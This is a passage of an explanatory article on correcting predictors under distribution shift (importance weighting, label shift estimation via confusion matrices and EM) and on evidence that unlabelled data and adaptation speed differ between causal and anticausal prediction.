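| *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* | Additive noise, two versions | 98 | 66% and 54% |
| *FoundCause* | Pretrained model | 102 | 76.5% (68.4% weighted) |
| Stienstra | File compressor | 102 | 66.7% (74.7% weighted) |
| Stienstra | SLOPE, which prefers the direction with the shorter description | 100 | 73% (77.2% weighted) |

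The weighted figures give less influence to pairs from the same source. They make the pretrained model look much less impressive, since two older methods in the same comparison reach 68.9% and 69.8%. Stienstra's results are provisional because they come from a preliminary working paper for which an AI agent ran the experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the compressor's weighted accuracy is also wide, from 63% to 85%, because there are so few pairs. Stienstra's rerun includes the method of Daniušis and colleagues from the squaring example, which scored 66.1% or 54.5% depending on its settings.

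Published accuracies are hard to compare because researchers score their methods differently. SLOPE's original paper reported 82.4%, which Stienstra attributes to leaving out the pairs on which the method gave no answer. *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (2025) removed nine pairs with discrete values and warns that its selection may differ from earlier ones. According to *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026), causes in the collection are also more often discrete than effects, so a method can score well without detecting causal direction, by choosing the variable with fewer distinct values as the cause.

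An accuracy of around 70% is low for deciding how to treat a shift. When the share of positive tests at the clinic fell to 10.8%, the correct probability after a positive result was 50% in one direction and 8.3% in the other. Someone who knows how the clinic obtained its labels can usually settle the direction without statistics. The statistical methods are more useful for pairs of numerical measurements whose history nobody knows, and even then the user first has to rule out a hidden common cause.

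## How is a predictor corrected once the shifting variable is known?

The correction depends on the direction of prediction and on whether the cause distribution or the mechanism has changed. If the cause distribution has changed in causal prediction, one can refit the model with more weight on training examples that resemble the new inputs. If it has changed in anticausal prediction, one can estimate the new class frequencies from unlabelled inputs and use them to rescale the predictor's probabilities. If the mechanism has changed, correcting the predictor usually requires new labels, unless the change has a simple form.

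### Weighting the training examples

Even under covariate shift, a model that only approximates P(Y|X) can need correcting, because it fits best where the training inputs were common. Importance weighting moves the best fit to where the new inputs are, by counting each training example in proportion to

w(x) = P′(x) / P(x)

Each training example gets the weight w(x) = P′(x)/P(x), where P is the training distribution and P′ is the target distribution. An input that is three times as common in the target domain as in the training data therefore counts three times. The weighted average error on the training data then estimates the average error in the target domain, because P(x) P(y|x) w(x) = P′(x) P(y|x).

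In the earlier example with Y = X², the best straight line for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 was X − 1/6. If the new inputs lie in the same range but have density 2x, the weight is 2x and the best line becomes 1.2X − 0.3. The new line's mean squared error on the new inputs is 1/300, compared with 1/180 for the old line. On the old inputs, the new line's error is 1/100, which is higher than the old line's 1/180. A model with an X² term fits exactly in both cases, so weighting doesn't improve it.

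The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target domain must also have occurred in training. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the new inputs extend to X = 2, reweighting the training examples cannot determine the curve beyond 1.

Reweighting gives noisy results when the training and deployment data overlap little. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training patients are over 80, but half the patients at a new clinic are. Reweighting then counts each of the ten 50 times and everyone else about half a time. By a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight, a weighted average over all 1,000 patients is only about as precise as a plain average over 40. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, note that one may prefer the biased unweighted model to a noisy weighted one.

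The weights also have to come from data. One approach is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, its odds that an input is new are an estimate of w(x). Lipton and colleagues object that these estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Estimating the new class frequencies

In anticausal prediction, the correction is easy if someone knows the new class frequencies. The rule for rescaling odds extends to any number of classes:

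P′(y|x) = w(y) P(y|x) / Σⱼ w(j) P(j|x), where w(y) = P′(y) / P(y)

Researchers sometimes create the shift themselves. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study, which recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If a model trained on data from such a study gives someone a 90% chance of having a disease that affects 1% of the population, the corrected chance is 8.3%.

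More often nobody knows the new frequencies. The confusion-matrix method estimates them from unlabelled inputs. A confusion matrix records how often a classifier predicts each class for cases that truly belong to each class. Lipton and colleagues, who trace forms of the estimate back to epidemiology in 1966, proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier on half of the labelled data.
2. Use the other half to estimate P(ŷ|y), the probability that the classifier predicts class ŷ when the true class is y.
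3. Run the classifier on the new inputs and record the share it assigns to each class, P′(ŷ).
4. Solve the equations P′(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ|y) P′(y) for the new class frequencies P′(y).

The classifier sees only X, so if P(X|Y) has not changed, P(ŷ|Y) has not changed either. This holds even for an inaccurate classifier.

The earlier clinic calculation is an example, with the test as the classifier. When 10.8% of new patients test positive, the prevalence is (0.108 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1%, and rescaling the odds gives an 8.3% chance of disease after a positive test.

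Small errors in the measured share of positive tests can greatly change the result. A share of 11.8% would give a prevalence of 2.25% and a 17% chance of disease after a positive test, about twice the correct figure. An error of that size is common in a sample of 1,000 patients, where the standard error of the share is about one percentage point. In about one such sample in five, fewer than 10% of patients would test positive and the estimated prevalence would be negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

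Errors in the confusion matrix have a similar effect, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that solving the equations can amplify them. If the clinic had estimated the false positive rate at 9% instead of 10%, it would have calculated a prevalence of 2.2% from the same 10.8%.

A weak test makes the prevalence estimate much less reliable. Any error in the measured share of positives is multiplied by 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1) in the estimate. This factor is 1.25 for the clinic's test but 10 for a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55. With the weak test, a prevalence of 1% produces 45.1% positives, so measuring 46.1% instead would raise the estimate from 1% to 11%.

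Lipton and colleagues prove a general version. With m labelled examples for the confusion matrix, n new inputs and K classes, and enough labelled data, the squared error of the estimated weights is very likely to be at most

(constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log m / m + K log n / n)

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix of joint probabilities, and it is zero if the classifier can't distinguish some classes. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared true weights, and it is large when a class that was rare in training has become common. Anyone who can choose the training cases but doesn't know what shift to expect should therefore collect equal numbers from each class.

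### Using the predicted probabilities

The confusion-matrix method usually counts only the predicted classes, so it treats a 51% prediction like a 99% one. Saerens and colleagues keep the probabilities by using expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables:

1. Take the old class frequencies as a first guess.
2. Rescale the predicted probabilities for every new input, as if the guess were correct.
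3. Average the rescaled probabilities over the new inputs, and use the averages as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

At the clinic, the guesses go from 10% to 6.5%, 4.8% and 3.9%, and slowly approach 1%. The final guess is the prevalence that makes the observed inputs most likely. With a single yes-or-no test, this matches the earlier answer, but a predictor that outputs graded probabilities gives EM more information.

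Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each and then varied the share of one class in test sets of 1,000 cases:

| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
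| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM came closer at both extremes, but both methods underestimated the shift. A likely reason is that the network was more accurate, and its confidence better justified, on its own training data than on new cases. Saerens and colleagues estimated the confusion matrix on the training data, whereas Lipton and colleagues set data aside for it.

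Overconfidence is the main weakness of EM. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a classifier is right 80% of the time but always gives its prediction a probability of 90%. If one class falls to 10% of cases, the classifier will assign 26% of cases to it. A classifier that was right 90% of the time would assign 26% of cases to that class if its true share were 20%, so EM estimates 20% instead of 10%. This example is simplified from *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which proves that EM finds the right class frequencies, given enough data, if the probabilities are calibrated and the classifier can distinguish the classes.

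Modern neural networks often need recalibrating first. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) does this on held-out labelled data by dividing the network's raw scores by one constant and adding a separate constant for each class. Leaving out the class constants, as a popular method does, can make the average prediction for a class differ from its true frequency. The paper uses the average calibrated predictions as the old class frequencies, so that EM estimates no shift when there is none. It also proves that the likelihood has no false peaks where EM could get stuck. Saerens and colleagues had considered such peaks possible.

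Alexandari and colleagues found that EM with this calibration outperformed the confusion-matrix methods on images of digits, everyday objects and retinas. Garg and colleagues found that its squared errors were 2 to 10 times smaller, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they gave EM only the predicted classes, so it came from the finer detail in the probabilities. But they created their shifts by resampling images according to their labels, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed by construction. Their results can help in choosing an estimator where label shift holds, but a hospital can't count on the same accuracy if its equipment has also changed.

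Once the new frequencies are known, one can either rescale the predictions or retrain the model with weights w(y). Rescaling takes less computation. It is also usually safer for large neural networks, because a network that can fit every training example exactly may do so regardless of the weights. If the frequencies keep changing, the user must also choose how much past data to use when estimating them. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window reduces sampling error but makes the estimate less current.

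### When the inputs can't determine the frequencies

All of these methods need different class frequencies to produce different distributions of inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues call a mechanism with this property an injective conditional. When X and Y take finitely many values, the table of P(X|Y) must have full rank, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. This requires at least as many possible inputs as classes.

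Imagine a test with three results:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Mild disease | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Severe disease | 0% | 20% | 80% |

A town where everyone has the mild disease produces the same test results as a town where half the people are healthy and half are severely ill. More patients won't help, but a second test that distinguishes mild disease from the other two might. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes that a classifier can't separate. This can't recover the merged classes' individual frequencies, but it can still estimate those of the other classes accurately. Every class must also appear in the training data, so none of these methods can detect a new disease.

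### Correcting a changed mechanism

If P(X|Y) changes in an arbitrary way, unlabelled inputs are not enough. Some restricted changes are still correctable.

One case is an additive noise model in which only the noise changes. Suppose a gauge measures a true value with variance 1 and adds an independent error with variance 0.25, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. The readings have variance 1.25, and the best estimate of the true value is 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the reading. Now suppose the variance of the readings rises to 2. If the distribution of true values hasn't changed, the error must now have variance 1, and the factor falls to 0.5. The best estimate for a reading of 2 therefore falls from 1.6 to 1.0.

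Schölkopf and colleagues apply this subtraction to whole distributions, which is called deconvolution. In causal prediction, this needs the new distribution of outcomes, but not outcomes paired with their inputs. They suggest fitting one function to both domains, while letting the noise differ between them, if paired examples from the new domain exist.

The gauge correction depends on knowing that the error changed. If the true values had become more variable instead, the factor would have risen to 0.875 and the same reading would give an estimate of 1.75. With normal distributions, the readings can't show which change happened, but with some other distributions they can. For example, if the true values are always 0 or 10, more measurement error widens the two peaks in the readings, while a change in how often each value occurs alters their heights. Schölkopf and colleagues describe their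 methods for making this distinction as "rough ideas".

A location-scale shift moves and stretches the distribution of the inputs within each class. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues studied such shifts in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) and also allowed the class frequencies to change. Suppose a blood marker averages 10 in healthy patients and 14 in sick ones, with little overlap. On a new machine, 70% of patients cluster around 12 and 30% around 16. The natural explanation is that the machine reads 2 units too high and that 30% of the patients are sick.

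The same readings would also fit a prevalence of 70% if the marker had risen by 6 in healthy patients and fallen by 2 in sick ones. An analyst can rule out this explanation by preferring small changes, or the same change in every class. Someone who knows how the machine works can judge whether that preference is reasonable.

### Why matching the inputs can do harm

A popular alternative is to learn features of the inputs that have the same distribution in both domains, and to predict from those. This can make prediction errors unavoidable if the class frequencies differ between the domains, even though it seems to remove the shift without anyone having to identify it.

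Suppose prevalence is 10% in the old domain and 30% in the new one, and the features have the same distribution in both. Any classifier that uses only these features will then label the same share of patients as sick in both domains. If that share is 10%, the classifier is wrong about at least 20% of patients in the new domain. Whatever the share, the error rates in the two domains add up to at least 20 percentage points.

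Zhao and colleagues proved a more general bound of this kind in 2019. The error arises because matching the features across domains makes some sick patients in the new domain look like healthy patients in the old one. Better training increases the error if it improves the match. Weighting the old examples by estimated class frequencies before matching removes this problem, though matching had seemed to make those estimates unnecessary.

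### Which data reduce the error

*On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much labelled source data and unlabelled target data help in causal and anticausal prediction. It measures excess risk, the extra prediction error compared with a predictor that knows the true target distribution. In the table, m is the number of labelled source examples, n the number of unlabelled target inputs, L the number of possible inputs and K the number of classes. The rates omit constant factors.

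| Direction | What changes | Does source data help? | Does target data help? | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | P(X), or nothing | Yes | No | L/m |
| Causal | P(Y\|X), with or without P(X) | No | No | Does not approach zero |
| Anticausal | Nothing | Yes | Yes | (K + 1)/(m + n) |
| Anticausal | P(Y) | Yes | Yes | 1/n + K/(m + n) |
| Anticausal | P(X\|Y) | Yes | Yes | K/n + 1/(m + n) |
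| Anticausal | Both | No | Yes | (K + 1)/n |

Each term in the rate is the number of unknown quantities divided by the number of examples that help estimate them. Under label shift, examples from both domains help estimate the mechanism, but only the new inputs help estimate the new class frequencies. With two classes and 1,000 new inputs, raising m from 10,000 to 100,000 therefore reduces the rate only from about 0.0012 to 0.0010.

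Wu and colleagues' simulations, with four possible inputs and two classes, were consistent with this. When the mechanism changed in causal prediction, the excess risk stayed near 0.34 however much data they added. Under label shift with 2,000 new inputs, more source data reduced the excess risk, but only to a fixed level above zero.

In the last row, unlabelled inputs are enough even though everything has changed. This requires recovering each class's distribution from the mixture, which Wu and colleagues call a strong condition. The clinic's test doesn't meet it, because the share of positives alone can't determine the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Even when the inputs form clear clusters, the clusters alone can't identify which one contains the sick patients. Wu and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes and, in the causal case, overlap.

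### When the correction is the wrong one

A wrong correction can be worse than none. If the clinic's share of positive results fell to 10.8% because a better test produces fewer false positives, the label shift correction lowers the chance of disease after a positive result from 50% to 8.3%, but the correct figure is 83%. The same correction would also be wrong for the wedding guests, whose risk has not changed.

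Correcting when nothing has changed also adds noise, so Lipton and colleagues recommend testing for a shift first. Under label shift, if the confusion matrix is invertible, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the shares of predicted classes have. Saerens and colleagues test for a shift by comparing how likely the new inputs are under the old class frequencies and under the estimated ones. On the artificial data above, their test detected a shift in all ten runs at each changed share and in none at the unchanged share of 50%.

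These tests assume label shift, so they can't confirm it, but an impossible estimate is a warning sign that the assumption is wrong. If only 6% of 1,000 patients test positive, the estimated prevalence is −5%. That is too far below zero to be due to chance, so the test itself has probably changed.

Another check is available when the inputs contain more detail than the estimate uses. Lipton and colleagues weight the old examples by the estimated w(y) and compare them with the new inputs, which should look alike under label shift. For instance, suppose the clinic also records whether a positive line is faint or strong. Among sick patients 20% have a faint line and 70% a strong one, and among healthy patients 8% and 2%. If a better test reduces both kinds of false positive to a fifth, the two explanations for the 10.8% differ:

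| Share of all patients | Faint line | Strong line |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence fell to 1% | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| Fewer false positives | 3.4% | 7.4% |

Mostly strong lines would be evidence against label shift. Finding otherwise wouldn't prove label shift, since the test could have changed and happened to produce the same pattern. Lipton and colleagues call their method one of the first things to try even where label shift doesn't hold. That advice is reasonable if someone will check the corrected predictions before the model is used, but risky otherwise.

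In causal prediction the inputs provide no such check, so only new outcomes can show whether P(Y|X) is still the same.

A few labels can show which shift has occurred when thousands of unlabelled inputs cannot. Among 50 patients who test positive at the clinic, a definitive examination should find about 4 cases if prevalence has fallen to 1%, and about 42 if the test has improved.

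## Has the predicted difference between the two directions been observed?

The evidence partly supports the predicted difference. In published comparisons, extra unlabeled inputs have improved anticausal prediction more than causal prediction, as the independence assumption implies. But these comparisons include few clearly causal data sets, and most compare different kinds of task. In simulations, a model whose parameters follow the causal order relearns faster after a shift in the cause, but it can be slower after a shift in the effect.

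### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled inputs, which is attractive because labels often cost much more than inputs. For example, a hospital may have 10,000 blood readings but only 20 confirmed diagnoses. The unlabelled readings improve the estimate of P(X), but a predictor needs P(Y|X). The readings can therefore help only if P(X) contains information about P(Y|X).

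In causal prediction, P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y|X) is the mechanism, so under the independence assumption P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X). If a model predicts strokes from blood pressure, we can learn from another 10,000 pressure readings how common each pressure is, but not how dangerous it is. Schölkopf and colleagues concluded in their 2012 paper that semi-supervised learning is "pointless" in this direction.

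In anticausal prediction, P(X) and P(Y|X) both depend on the mechanism P(X|Y). Suppose a disease raises a blood marker, and 10,000 readings form two clusters, one around 10 and one around 14. Twenty diagnoses are enough to show which cluster contains the sick patients, and the unlabelled readings then locate the boundary much more precisely than twenty patients could. This relies on the cluster assumption, that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. A 1998 theorem about learning from unlabelled data assumes instead that the inputs are independent of each other once the label is known. Schölkopf and colleagues noted in 2021 that one would normally expect this independence if the label causes the inputs.

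Under the hypothesis, unlabelled inputs may help anticausal prediction but are not guaranteed to. If the readings form no clusters and nothing else links P(X) to P(Y|X), extra readings may be useless in the anticausal direction too. Finding no gain in that direction is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, while a clear gain in the causal direction would be strong evidence against it.

### A proof for a simple case

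Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, prove the asymmetry for a guessing game. Y is an exact, increasing function f of X, and both lie between 0 and 1. At each step the learner sees a new x, guesses y and then finds out the right answer. Without unlabelled data, the learner draws straight lines between the known points. With them, the learner also knows the density p(x), and makes the curve steeper where inputs are common. A number s sets the strength of this adjustment. Over infinitely many steps, the total loss is

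Var(f′) − 2s Cov(f′, p) + s² Var(p)

Here f′ is the slope of f, and the loss is the squared error with extra weight on errors close to known points. As in the method of Daniušis and colleagues, the independence assumption makes the covariance zero if X is the cause and positive if X is the effect, unless Y equals X. Any adjustment therefore increases the loss when predicting effect from cause, but a small enough adjustment reduces it when predicting cause from effect.

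For example, suppose Y is uniform and causes X = √Y. The function to learn is Y = X², and X has density 2x. Given only the endpoints, the straight line between them predicts 0.5 for an input of 0.5. But only 25% of the unlabelled inputs lie below 0.5, so with s = 1 the adjusted prediction is 0.25, which is correct. The total loss falls from 1/3 to 0. Now suppose X has the same density but causes Y, and Y = X. The same adjustment changes a correct prediction of 0.5 to 0.25, and the total loss rises from 0 to 1/3.

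Janzing and Schölkopf call their model an oversimplification. It has no noise, and the learner doesn't know the best s in advance, because an uneven distribution of effects may come from the function or from an uneven distribution of causes. They deliberately gave X and Y the same range. In most applications X is a long list of numbers and Y is one of a few classes, and they warn that one could mistake the consequences of this difference for those of causal direction. Most of the comparisons on real data are open to that mistake.

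### The 2012 meta-analysis

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the hypothesis on results that other groups had published. They sorted the data sets by causal direction and checked where unlabelled data had helped. They grouped anticausal data sets with confounded ones, where the label and an input share a hidden cause, because P(X) may contain information about P(Y|X) in both cases.

| Data sets | Anticausal or confounded | Causal | Unclear |
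|---|---|---|---|
| 8 benchmark sets | 5 sets; helped in most | 1 set; no significant gain | 2 |
| 26 classification sets | 13 sets; helped in several | 3 sets; no significant gain | 10 |
| 31 regression sets | 7 sets; helped in all (p = 0.0156) | 9 sets; usually little gain (p = 0.6523) | 15 |

The benchmark results are the weakest evidence. The only causal task was predicting a protein's local structure from its amino acids, and the original study had used different methods for it than for the other seven tasks. The methods also had access to the test inputs during training, which, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, could help with either causal or anticausal prediction.

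The 26 classification data sets allow a cleaner comparison because all the results come from self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and then retrains on its own labels. Without unlabelled inputs, self-training reduces to the ordinary classifier, so any difference between the two comes from the unlabelled data. The three causal tasks were to predict which way a balance tips from the weights and their distances from the pivot, whether White can win from a given chess position, and where the splice sites are in a DNA sequence. There are only three of these tasks, so if self-training helped on half of all data sets regardless of direction, it would still fail on all three one time in eight.

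The regression sets have numerical targets, so they are less affected by the problem of comparing long lists of inputs with a few classes. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal sets. The p-value of 0.0156 is 2/2⁷, the smallest this test can give for seven pairs. For the nine causal sets, the p-value of 0.6523 is no evidence of an improvement, but nine sets are too few to rule one out.

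Schölkopf and colleagues tested each group separately but didn't test whether the groups differ. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish a difference. For instance, if unlabelled data had helped in five of the nine causal sets, an exact test comparing that with seven out of seven in the other group would give a p-value of about 0.09.

The sorting is also open to question. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the regression sets before analysing the results, which protects against adjusting the categories to fit them. But they call the sorting subjective in *Supplementary Material for: On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, where they give a reason for each choice. One heart disease data set appears in two of the three collections, and they marked it "unclear" in one and anticausal in the other. They counted a pollution data set as anticausal because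 the death rate influences how many residents are over 65, although residents' age surely influences the death rate too. In another set, the target is birth weight and one input records whether that weight was low, so the inputs already contain part of the answer.

These choices matter because there are so few sets. If one of the seven were reclassified as "unclear" and the other six still improved, the p-value would be 0.031. If two were reclassified, it would be 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

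### Unlabelled text

Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise with more data from published research on language. They recorded how much unlabelled inputs had improved the score in 55 causal cases, such as summarising and parsing, and 50 anticausal ones, such as judging a review's sentiment. They also recorded how much models had gained from adapting to a new domain.

| | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value of the difference |
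|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from unlabelled inputs | 0.04 points (55 cases) | 1.70 points (50 cases) | 0.011 |
| Average gain from adaptation | 5.18 points (22 cases) | 1.26 points (11 cases) | 0.023 |

Unlike the 2012 meta-analysis, this one tests the difference between the groups directly. The average gain on causal tasks is almost exactly zero, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the standard deviation of those gains was 4.23 points, so in some cases unlabelled data must have moved the score up or down by several points.

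The two groups also differ in ways other than causal direction. In many of the anticausal tasks, the model picks one of a few classes, while in causal tasks such as summarising and parsing, it produces a whole text or structure. Janzing and Schölkopf warned about this kind of difference. Jin and colleagues add that researchers have put more effort into some tasks than others, and that published results may be a biased selection.

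Schölkopf and von Kügelgen say the 2012 results corroborate the prediction and the language results are similar. This fairly describes the averages, but Schölkopf co-wrote both meta-analyses, and neither separates the effect of causal direction from the effects of other differences between tasks.

Jin and colleagues did isolate it in an artificial experiment. They encrypted English sentences with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Applying the cipher twice restores the original, so the two sides are symmetrical. They then chose one side as the effect and added random noise to it, for example by hiding or reordering words. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how closely an output matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

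| Cause and effect | Direction of prediction | Score with labelled data only | Gain from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English causes cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| English causes cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| Cipher causes English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| Cipher causes English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The difference is large and depends on the causal direction, regardless of which side is English. But part of it may come from the experiment's design. Training on the unlabelled text consisted of restoring corrupted sentences, which is very close to the anticausal task of recovering clean text from noisy text. In the causal task, the target contains random noise that no model can predict, which limits how much the score can improve. The gains in the causal task are small but not zero.

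### A shorter description of translations

Jin and colleagues also tested the independence assumption more directly, by checking whether a description of the data is shorter in the causal order. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, with the number of bits a neural network needs to encode the data. They trained the network on the first part of the data, counted the bits it needed to encode the next part, added that part to the training data and repeated the process. A language model encoded one text, and a translation model encoded the other text given the first.

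They applied this to six sets of translated sentences for which they knew the original language:

| Original and translation | Kilobits with the original first | Kilobits with the translation first |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish to English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English to French | 524 | 590 |
| French to English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish to French | 759 | 811 |
| French to Spanish | 721 | 761 |

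The causal order was shorter in five of the six sets. If each order were equally likely to be shorter, at least five of the six would match the prediction 11% of the time. The English and French results don't support the prediction, because starting with English was shorter whichever language was the original, which seems to reflect the languages or the models rather than the direction of translation. In the other two pairs of languages, the shorter order changed with the original. Jin and colleagues suggest that the exception may come from the small data set or from grammar and meaning that the two languages share. They know of no established way to calculate statistical significance for these lengths.

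### What the gains from adaptation measure

The adaptation results in the table above are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues expected larger gains on causal tasks, because a mechanism that stays the same in the new domain lets a model reuse what it has learned. But the studies adapted each model using a small labelled data set from the new domain, then compared it with a model that had not been adapted. The gain therefore measures how much the new labels help, not how well the old model works without them.

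The larger gains from new labels on causal tasks might mean that those models' performance dropped more under the shift. If the mechanism had not changed and the old model had learned it well, new labels would have added little. Suppose one model scores 80 in its original domain and 70 in the new one, and new labels raise the 70 to 75. Another model scores 80 in both domains, and new labels add nothing. The first model gains more, although the second handled the shift better.

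### Inputs that include causes and effects

For inputs that include both risk factors and symptoms, von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the useful information in unlabelled data should be in P(X_E|X_C), the distribution of the effect features given the cause features. The distribution of the causes alone should be useless, as before. If a test is almost always right, for instance, records of risk factors and test results are nearly as good as records of risk factors and confirmed diagnoses.

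Their method, conditional self-learning, first uses the labelled patients to fit two curves that predict the symptoms from the risk factors, one for sick patients and one for healthy patients. It then finds the unlabelled patient who lies closest to either curve, gives that patient the curve's label, refits the curve and continues until everyone has a label. They tested it on two medical data sets with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, and averaged the accuracy over 100 random selections:

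| Method | Diabetes | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, labelled patients only | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Conditional self-learning | 65.9% | 71.9% |
| Standard semi-supervised method (linear support vector machine) | 60.2% | 74.6% |

Conditional self-learning was the only method that beat logistic regression on both medical data sets and all three artificial ones. When von Kügelgen and colleagues swapped the cause and effect features, their methods did worse, as the theory predicts. But the standard method, which ignores causal direction, did better on the heart disease data, so a large gain there didn't require using the causal structure.

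### Pretraining

Engineers now usually pretrain large models on unlabelled text or images, then adapt them to a task. Pretraining helps with causal tasks such as summarising as well as with anticausal ones. On a strict reading of the hypothesis, it should not help with causal tasks, because articles alone contain no information about how people summarise them.

One reply is that the hypothesis concerns P(Y|X), while engineers usually measure average error. von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that knowing P(X) can reduce a limited model's average error without improving the estimate of P(Y|X), because the model can be fitted most closely at the inputs that matter most to the average. In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to Y = X², unlabelled inputs help to choose the best line, although they contain no information about the curve. The paper also cites proofs that some semi-supervised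 methods reduce a form of average error whatever the causal direction.

Another reply is that labels are scarce. A model could learn everything it needs from unlimited labelled examples, but when it has only a few hundred, it helps to have already learned which pixels form an edge or which words have similar meanings. This explains why pretraining is useful, but the objection is still partly right, because features that describe articles well help with summarising only if P(X) and P(Y|X) have something in common.

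The inputs and the mechanism may well have something in common, because people produce both the inputs and the labels. Someone who summarises an article learned the language from similar articles, much as the doctor in the earlier example adapted to her patients. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail where mechanisms evolved together or where a hidden cause influences both the inputs and the mechanism. Pretraining text also contains many summaries and translations, so it includes outputs too. Extra outputs can help causal prediction even if the assumption holds, because the outputs are effects and their distribution depends on the mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues describe how this can work when the noise is additive. Jin and colleagues excluded studies with extra outputs from their survey.

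These replies are plausible, but they weaken the hypothesis considerably. It now implies only that unlabelled data should help less, rather than not at all, on a causal task if the model can represent the mechanism and nothing links the mechanism to the inputs. A defender can also explain away almost any gain by using one of the replies or by arguing that the task is anticausal. For example, von Kügelgen and colleagues count digit recognition among the successes of semi-supervised learning in anticausal prediction, but if the labels record what annotators saw, the task is causal and the same success counts against the hypothesis.

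A fairer test would keep the task the same and change only the direction, as the cipher experiment does. Translation allows this with natural data. Jin and colleagues mention that translation researchers have found that gains from semi-supervised learning differ between the two directions.

### Relearning after a shift

The other prediction researchers have tested is about how fast a model relearns. One model can store P(C) and P(E|C), and another can store P(E) and P(C|E). If only the distribution of the cause changes, the first model has to relearn only P(C), while the second has to relearn both parts.

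*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) compares how quickly causal and anticausal models adapt after a shift in the cause. With ten possible causes and ten possible effects, P(C) has 9 free probabilities and P(E|C) has 90, so the causal model has to relearn 9 probabilities and the anticausal model all 99. In 10,000 simulated runs, the causal model relearned faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 new examples, and with enough data both models became equally good. Bengio and colleagues propose using this difference in speed to infer causal direction. They changed only the cause in this experiment, and they expected a smaller advantage if the mechanism had changed.

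Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) found in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that the advantage can disappear or even reverse. They point out that the speed of this kind of training generally depends more on the squared distance between the old and new parameters than on the number of parameters to relearn. They prove that when the cause and effect have K possible values each, this distance after a shift in the cause is at least K times as large for the anticausal model as for the causal one.

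They then changed the effect instead, drawing it from a new distribution regardless of the cause. The causal model stores a separate distribution of the effect for each value of the cause, so with 20 values it has to learn the new distribution 20 times. The anticausal model stores the distribution of the effect once. It also has to learn that the effect no longer carries information about the cause, but it has less to relearn overall if the new distribution is far from the old one.

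Their simulations used 100 random starting distributions of each kind:

| Simulated data | Faster after a shift in the cause | Faster after a shift in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, with all distributions equally likely | Causal model, by a wide margin | Anticausal model |
| Categories, with each cause leading mainly to a few effects | Causal model, slightly | Neither |
| Normally distributed variables | Causal model, slightly | Neither |

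In the first row, the causal model's lead after a shift in the cause was larger than its deficit after a shift in the effect, so it would be faster on average if both shifts were equally common. But inferring causal direction from the speed of relearning, without knowing which variable shifted, can give the wrong answer. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, and finds that the two models adapt equally fast when only the attribute's distribution shifts, because both store that distribution in the same way.

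*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to systems of 10 and 20 variables. Models were trained to predict each variable from its direct causes, its direct effects, both, or all the other variables. Those that used only the causes adapted fastest, and their advantage was greater where each variable had few connections. However, the shifts favoured the causes-only models. Each shift replaced one variable with random values, which cut its link to its causes. Any model that used this variable to predict one of its causes then became less accurate, whereas a model that used only causes had just one mechanism to relearn.

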